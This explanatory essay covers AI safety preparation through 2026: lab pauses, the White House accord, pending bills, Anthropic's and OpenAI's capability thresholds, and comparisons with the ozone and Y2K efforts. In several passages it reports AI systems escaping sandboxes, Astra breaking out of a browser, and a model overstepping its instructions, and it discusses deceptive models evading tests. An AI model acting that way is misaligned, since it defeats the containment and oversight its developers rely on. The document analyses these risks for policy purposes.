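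The table covers only the two companies. A catastrophe would harm the public far more than shareholders, so the public might want both companies to hold back even when racing suited them both. There are also more than two developers, and one that stays out of an agreement can undermine it.

### What people did in 2026

In the events after July 2026, Coxon's resignation was one case where concern led to personal sacrifice. According to NDTV, he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested, so he probably gave up a good deal of money as well as his job. His departure made others talk, but it could not by itself make any system safer.

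OpenAI also gave up training time to prepare. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. A second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. This fully counts as preparation, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that outside evaluators had found several more vulnerabilities by late October.

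The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer that stopped all work for 25 days would fall behind by about a fifth of a doubling, and OpenAI did not stop everything. OpenAI also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding problems with its alignment. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that a day later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as capable as the existing Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI made real sacrifices, larger than the prisoner's dilemma would predict for a company acting alone, but they were small enough that it could keep its place in the race.

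The best-known statements of September required much less of the people who made them. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, but letting them in doesn't by itself slow development. The leaders agreed that the industry should slow down, but none promised to do so first.

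On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

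The accord has since become more specific. A White House task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on December 3. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Mowshowitz adds that the accord gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, which matters because competitors who jointly limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Auditors and permission to coordinate could be enough if the real situation is like the second version of the Alpha and Beta example, but they will not be enough if it is like the first, because the accord contains no penalty.

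Congress moved more slowly. In mid-September, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), but it would have no legal force unless enacted.

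*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed plans, available by early December, for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach, so the government may already be exercising more control than its public statements suggest. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which would impose the mutual restraint the companies say they want.

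Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI might by then complete tasks more than 20 times as long as today's. The bill also has to pass, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Any law therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

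### Rivalry with China as a reason

Trump's opposition to slowing down AI may reflect a choice between two dangers rather than neglect, though other people may think the choice was wrong. In September he said he had no concerns about extinction but worried about what would happen if America failed to "win AI". If China would carry on regardless, an American pause might leave the world facing much the same danger while China gained the economic and military advantage. The Alpha and Beta table applies to countries as well as companies, and a government in the situation shown in its first version has a respectable reason to race.

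This explanation is probably partly right, but it has problems. Trump dismissed the risk of extinction rather than saying that rivalry outweighed it, and according to SmarterArticles he was soon calling such fears a hoax. If he thought the danger was imaginary, he didn't weigh it against competition with China. AP also reports that he sees the industry as an engine for the stock market, which would be a motive to support it even without that competition.

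His administration has not consistently put the rivalry first either. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Such sales may keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, as supporters argue, but the chips would also help China train better models, which is odd to allow if the main fear is falling behind.

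Rivalry is also a much better argument against a long pause than against other precautions. Compulsory reports of serious incidents, or a legally binding audit, would occupy some of a company's staff but hardly reduce its lead over China. The administration chose to leave even these voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a general preference that does not depend on what China does.

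If fear of China is the main obstacle, the administration should be eager for an agreement that lets both countries slow down and check on each other. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks require little of either government, and the first major concession would be for one to let the other's inspectors see what it is training.

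## Threats that societies did prepare for

Governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and companies and public bodies repaired their computers before the year 2000. They did so despite free-riding, commercial rivalry and politicians' focus on the next election, all of which also hold back preparation for AI. Both cases are evidence that people can prepare for a distant technological danger.

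### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, largely because they are stable and not very poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from radiation that causes skin cancer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

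The danger was then only a calculation, as nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. Manufacturers called it speculation. In 1975 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, ran newspaper advertisements promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Many American shoppers gave up CFC sprays anyway, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were easy replacements. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and DuPont cut back its research into alternatives in the early 1980s, when further regulation looked unlikely.

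In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors. On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs in little more than a decade. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole, and aircraft were still over Antarctica that month taking the measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine.

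The European Community, whose producers exported much of their output, resisted deep cuts in CFCs for most of the negotiations. In Washington, the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. But government estimates cited by the economist Scott Barrett put the treaty's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits to the country at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Cutting CFCs was therefore worthwhile for it whatever other countries did, so it did not face the prisoner's dilemma that two AI companies may face.

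Producers also had less to lose than their lobbying suggested. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. The replacements cost several times as much per kilogram, but the gas is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Some users saved money. Northern Telecom, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, reported spending about $1 million to stop using it and saving about $4 million.

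Governments later tightened the treaty to a complete ban, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances it covers, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Factories still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, a use the treaty largely exempts. Leaks of these chemicals could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to April 2026 research described in *Repair delayed*.

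### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. A pension system that subtracted 35 from 00 would calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s, when failures began to appear. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000.

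The Y2K repairs were tedious. Engineers had to find every date in code that was often decades old, then either lengthen the years to four digits or add a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. They then set the clocks forward on test machines to see what failed. The consulting firm Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, partly because companies also used the deadline to replace old equipment.

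When the date came, power grids, banks and airlines kept working, and the failures were scattered. The United States lost some of its satellite intelligence for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, so doctors gave 154 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the Year 2000 computer bug caused so little trouble because of the repairs or because the threat had been exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the effort was unnecessary, since organizations could have fixed most faults as they appeared. Countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and spent little, and many small businesses had done nothing, yet none of them suffered much more than the well prepared. Defenders of the effort, such as the software engineer Martyn Thomas, reply that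 the repairs removed large numbers of serious faults. They also note that countries that spent little depended less on computers and received corrected software that suppliers had written for other customers.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the spending. A bank that repaired the program holding its customers' accounts probably spent well, because it could not have closed for weeks to fix the fault afterwards, while a school that paid consultants to certify its photocopiers probably wasted its money. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence against spending the last few billion dollars, but weaker evidence against spending the first few.

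### The prevention paradox

The dispute is an example of the **prevention paradox**, in which successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a different problem, that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering each person very little.)

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. A real threat causes a disaster 80% of the time if nobody prepares and 4% of the time if people do. If nobody prepares and no disaster follows, the chance that the threat was real falls to about 17%. If people prepare and no disaster follows, it falls only to about 49%, so the lack of a disaster is almost no evidence either way. People who forget the preparation will treat the two cases alike, conclude that the experts raised a false alarm, and resist paying for preparation next time.

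The paradox is just as convenient for someone who sells useless precautions, since he can credit them for every disaster that does not happen. Telling useful precautions from useless ones takes evidence other than the absence of a disaster. For the year 2000 problem, engineers could point to programs that failed when they set the clocks forward, and Quiggin could point to countries that did little to prepare.

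There is only one ozone layer, so scientists use models to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Models also matter because the weather can hide the treaty's effect in any one year. The *WMO Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that this hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

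The paradox will probably be worse for AI. If companies add safeguards and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to see what would have happened without them, and the models used to estimate it are far less reliable than models of atmospheric chemistry. The best available evidence may come from testing the same system with and without its safeguards.

### Why climate change went differently

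Scientists understood the basic cause of global warming before they knew about the threat to ozone. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming from the late 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that these projections had been mostly accurate. The company nevertheless publicly cast doubt on such projections for years. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

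In Braun's *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (2023), the head of the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, calls the ozone treaty a precedent that shows what can be done about fossil fuels. The chemistry of the two problems is similarly well understood, but the economics were very different. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, using an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. That estimate depends heavily on the discount rate and probably understates the benefits, but American politicians were seeing figures like it. Fossil fuels also supplied most of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were a minor product line.

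Cheap substitutes are often a result of preparation as well as a reason for it. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, partly because governments had subsidised solar power when it was expensive. DuPont resumed its research on replacements for CFCs in 1986, once it expected regulation.

### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Year 2000 | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
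| **Fixed date or measurable signal** | A measured hole over Antarctica | An exact date | A steady rise in temperature, with much noise | Test scores measure ability, not harm |
| **Agreed cause** | Strong theory in 1974, confirmed in 1987 | Yes, from the start | Yes among scientists, though lobbies disputed it | Experts disagree about the danger itself |
| **Cheap substitute** | Yes for sprays, within years for the rest | Repair, at a high but bearable cost | Not for decades | None with the same abilities |
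| **Few producers** | Yes | No, but each owner suffered its own failures | No | Few at the frontier, more just behind it |
| **Visible victims** | Few, but people already feared skin cancer | A few early failures | Many, often far away and hard to attribute | Some, though not of the worst outcomes |

AI is most like the ozone case in that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. A government or treaty could therefore in principle reach them all. The biggest difference is that CFC makers could sell other gases that cooled refrigerators just as well, whereas no safer product does everything that an advanced AI system does. A company whose whole business is such systems also has far more to lose than DuPont had.

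An organisation that ignored the year 2000 problem could expect its own payroll to fail on a known date, so organisations prepared mostly out of self-interest. Their example is less encouraging for AI, because a developer that neglects safety passes much of the harm to outsiders.

Four cases cannot show which features matter most, especially when people choose the cases knowing how they ended. These features make preparation easier but don't guarantee it, as leaded petrol shows. It had few producers and visible victims, since refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job as the lead. The United States still took about seventy years to ban leaded petrol.

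### Thresholds fixed in advance

AI has no fixed deadline like January 1, 2000, but people can create something similar by deciding early what they will treat as a signal to act. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections are in place.

Supporters expect such thresholds to prevent two kinds of evasion. The AI effect should matter less, because the company defined the dangerous ability before any model had it and cannot easily call it trivial afterwards. Delay should also be harder, because the company chose its response when any sacrifice was still far off, and now only has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The thresholds can do this only if tests can detect the ability in time, the response is specific, and the company would lose something by changing its promise.

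In a 1975 advertisement, DuPont made an early promise of this kind but did not specify what evidence would count. When three senators reminded the company of its promise in early March 1988, it answered that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and nine days after that DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company kept its promise, but only after governments had agreed to halve production.

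### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such policy for AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, groups of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

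The policy did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) credits it with the filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. These filters are part of the third safety level, which the company activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic also kept adjusting its terms. In October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the risks did not call for such protection. That may be true, but a threshold is supposed to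 settle such questions before the company gets close to it.

The rewrite of February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic gives three reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more capable models are out before they finish.
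- **Governments had not followed.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act, but its own uncertainty made a weak case, and politics had turned towards competitiveness.
- **One company could not meet the higher levels alone.** It cites a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable states is not currently possible.

According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would be like the company in the Alpha and Beta example that holds back while its rival races. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer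 believes it has a significant lead, even if the danger is unchanged.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its overall risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to think it was better on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and since 2024 a footnote had let it relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards.

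Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously enough to act against its own interests, and publishing a report that rates the risk as too high but justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard any lab's safety promises as worthless.

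That last conclusion goes too far, because the safeguards for the third level survived. Anthropic did abandon its promise to do something that would have made it lose its place in the race, and a promise of that kind was the main reason to fix thresholds in advance. Anthropic was right to admit that it no longer intended to keep the pledge, but the admission does not restore the protection. By July 8, the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log of the later version.

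### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds faced a harder test six months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a broad goal. OpenAI is then to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

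*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI confirmed that it had in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken control of the underlying machine. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

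It is debatable whether this counts as a halt. OpenAI described its two-week training pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold alone might not have caused it. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The large training run OpenAI had held back longest restarted on August 28, four days before the company declared Astra Critical. By then, in OpenAI's view, the necessary safeguards existed, so the condition for a halt no longer applied.

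OpenAI gave something up by delaying parts of Astra's development and restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The test results were encouraging too. Astra stayed within its instructions in the tests that followed the Hugging Face incident, and it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

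But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without quantifying what is sufficient. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of attempts, which may or may not be acceptable given that other filters back up the refusals. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but left the details of the response open, then decided them within weeks while a valuable product waited. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had likewise left its higher safety levels largely undefined. These details are difficult to write early, as both companies would say, but without them a threshold mainly ensures that a company will think hard before it proceeds.

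The Montreal Protocol also changed repeatedly, but governments changed it together and mostly made it stricter, from a 50% cut to a complete ban. They drew on regular assessments by scientists who did not work for the producers. AI companies, by contrast, write their own thresholds, judge whether they have crossed them and can revise them alone. California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

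The existing thresholds also fit slow-onset threats poorly. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The 2023 version of its framework also included persuasion, which is closer to the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes. A gradual loss of people's skills or political influence would not cross any of these thresholds, and since no single company's model causes such a loss, a company threshold may be the wrong tool. A government would have to set a threshold based on changes in society rather than the abilities of a model.

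## When bias is a fair explanation of disagreement about AI risk

Governments are unlikely to limit the slow effects of AI unless enough people think those effects are dangerous. People disagree about the danger, and each side attributes the other's view to psychology. Worried people call calm people complacent, and calm people say that films about robots have influenced the worried too much. Either explanation may be right about a particular person, but neither shows how dangerous AI is.

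### What the origin of a belief can show

The **genetic fallacy** is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of the fallacy, in which people explain how an opponent came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he warns against diagnosing opponents before answering them.

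The origin of a belief sometimes matters. A smoke alarm with a jammed button rings whether or not there is a fire, so its ringing is not evidence of one. Similarly, if a person would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that they hold it is not a reason to accept it. Showing this is called debunking the belief, though a debunked belief may still be true.

Suppose someone puts the chance that an AI system is dangerous at 10%, and then an engineer who worked on it issues a public warning. The warning should change that estimate according to how much more likely the engineer would be to give it if the system were dangerous than if it were safe.

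| The engineer | Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Listener's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the evidence | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Would probably warn in any case | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Has a lot to lose by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The second engineer's warning is worthless as evidence, so it leaves the estimate at 10% instead of lowering it towards zero. The third engineer often keeps quiet about real dangers, so her warning counts the most. Real motives are seldom as strong as the second engineer's, so a partly biased person's warning should still carry some weight, though less than an unbiased person's.

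Showing that someone is biased also gives us less reason to trust their judgment, but it doesn't refute their argument. A mathematician who proves a theorem to impress her father has still proved it, and other people can check the steps without trusting her.

### One calm belief and one alarmed belief

Many people believe that developers will keep advanced AI under control. Suppose an executive with a lot of shares in an AI company believes this after a model behaves well in a test. When the next model breaks out of its test environment, he says that catching it proves the monitoring works. He would probably have kept his belief whatever happened, so his confidence is not evidence of safety.

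That does not show the belief is wrong. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) describes how the AI pioneer Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. Anyone can examine these claims without trusting LeCun, and the executive's shares do not affect whether they are true.

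An alarmed belief can be just as insensitive to evidence. Someone who thinks advanced AI will deceive and overpower people may take every misbehaving model as proof, and every well-behaved model as proof that it is hiding something. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the more defensible claim that no test can guarantee the absence of deception. A test can still provide evidence about whether a model is deceptive.

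Under the rules of probability, good and bad behaviour on the same test can't both raise a person's estimate of the danger. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she puts the danger at 20%, thinks there is a 30% chance that the next test will reveal misbehaviour, and would raise her estimate to 34% if it did. Good behaviour then has to lower her estimate to 14% (0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%). If she expects deceptive models to pass the test, good behaviour will lower her estimate by less, but it can't raise it. Anyone alarmed that GPT-5.6 Sol often overstepped its instructions in OpenAI's test should find it at least slightly reassuring that Astra never did.

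### What the two sides argue about

Truong and colleagues, who study organisations, looked for where arguments about AI risk diverge. They collected transcripts of 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, up to April 2025. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones that the argument needed. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value.

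The researchers paired each of 26 optimistic arguments about human extinction with each of 43 pessimistic ones and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They then used the models to look for the earliest premise on which the two speakers disagreed. It concerned causes in 37% of the pairs, forecasts in 27%, present facts in 19%, definitions in 17% and values in only 1%. Many of the disputes over causes were about whether engineers design an AI system's behaviour or whether it emerges from training in ways they cannot foresee. On jobs, the usual dispute was about whether past technologies are a reliable guide.

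Accusations of bias play a fairly small part. A September 2026 revision of the paper lists the arguments about whether precaution is premature or overdue. In six of the 13 pessimistic arguments, six speakers blame complacency or denial. The 19 optimistic arguments include two that a century of robot fiction is to blame, one that prominent men fear losing their status as the cleverest people around, and one that the fear of doom is like a new religion.

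The percentages make these results look more precise than they are. All 1,072 disagreements come from just 69 arguments, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. Earlier work by two of the researchers found that language models attribute disagreements to causal beliefs too often, which may have inflated the main finding. The original version found almost no moral disagreement, but in the revision, which compares many more pairs, values account for about 11% of the disagreements. Two people did check 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

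The method also treats speakers' stated reasons as their real ones. A guest who is actually motivated by money or fear will still offer premises, and the models will record them. The study therefore can't rule out bias, but it identifies questions that would remain even if no one had such motives.

### Biases that push towards alarm

People tend to think an event is likely if they can easily picture it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher figure, although adding an event cannot make a prediction more probable. A detailed story about an AI takeover can mislead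 readers in the same way. But a sceptic who shows that one story is improbable has not shown that catastrophe is improbable, because there may be many other routes to it. People also tend to think gradual disempowerment is less likely than a sudden takeover because it is harder to picture.

Fiction depicted some of the dangers people now associate with AI long before there was any evidence for them. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers and that some college courses use it to teach AI. Because people feared such machines before they existed, it does look as though they would fear them whether or not the danger were real. However, fiction can also encourage complacency, since a danger that sounds like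 a film plot is easy to laugh at. It also explains the public's readiness to fear robots much better than it explains technical arguments about badly specified goals.

Self-selection can make a field look more worried than the evidence warrants. Suppose 1,000 students look into AI risk and 100 come away worried. If half of the worried students and one in a hundred of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 50 worried people and nine who are not. About 85% of these specialists would then be worried, compared with 10% of all the students. AI companies probably select in the other direction, because people who expect AI to kill everyone seldom apply to build it. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers in general is less prone to this problem, though people who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

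Money is another possible source of bias. Safety researchers need funders to believe that there is a problem, and Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp report in their position paper for AlgorithmWatch that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Companies may also benefit from warnings, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. If that motive dominated, technology executives should have been among the most pessimistic guests on Fridman's podcast. Truong and colleagues found that they were somewhat less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, although the difference was only marginally significant. Some people who gave warnings also acted against their financial interests. Coxon left before his equity had vested, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 to speak more freely.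 They resemble the third engineer in the table more than the second.

### What critics of the warnings say

After Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that society had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. He writes that interviewers assume the people who build AI know best, greet their claims with awe, and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. Ball thinks enthusiasts and prophets of doom are closer than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's immense power. Companies, he argues, encourage the idea that AI is the work of geniuses whom nobody else can understand, and that progress is a law of nature. He calls AGI an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell. Ball also thinks AI is dangerous, but his concerns are disinformation, lost jobs and the companies' power. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on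 science policy, who fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" will distract governments from the hard work of regulating existing technology.

Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an expert on its effects. Kokotajlo, for example, predicted the technology far better than what society would do with it. But Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. This comes close to the genetic fallacy, because the industry could have framed the whole debate for its own benefit and still be right about the danger.

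The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She suspects that some warnings are partly marketing. She also sees prediction as a form of power, because prophets impose their view of the future on others, and frightened people may hand more control to whoever promises safety. In her words, "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". She compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's lives.

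Véliz takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that nobody knows the risk. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, whereas superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Yet she thinks the superforecasters are closer to the truth, which seems inconsistent with the view that such predictions contain little information about the world. Ignorance is also a poor reason for calm, since nobody should assume that an untested medicine is harmless. Her point about power is stronger, and it applies equally to people who promise abundance. Those who warn of a catastrophe to prevent it already agree with her that the future depends on what people do.

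Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to how some philosophers and companies reason about them. If writers treat AGI as inevitable, the debate becomes about how to align it, not whether to build it. If they multiply even a small chance of extinction by countless future generations, the result outweighs any present violation of human rights. The probabilities come from opinion polls rather than repeated trials. Such calculations may also favour dangers with short, simple causes. Loi and colleagues describe a slower route to collapse, in which rights violations erode democracy and countries then fail to coordinate, leaving them unable to deal with existential threats. They add that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies because it does not threaten current profits.

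The objection about future generations is a good one against arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, without counting anyone unborn, so a critic has to challenge the 10%. The complaint about inevitability doesn't apply to people who want to ban superintelligence. Loi and colleagues' charge that distant risks cost companies nothing was more convincing when they published it in September 2025 than a year later, when OpenAI had paused training and withdrawn a model.

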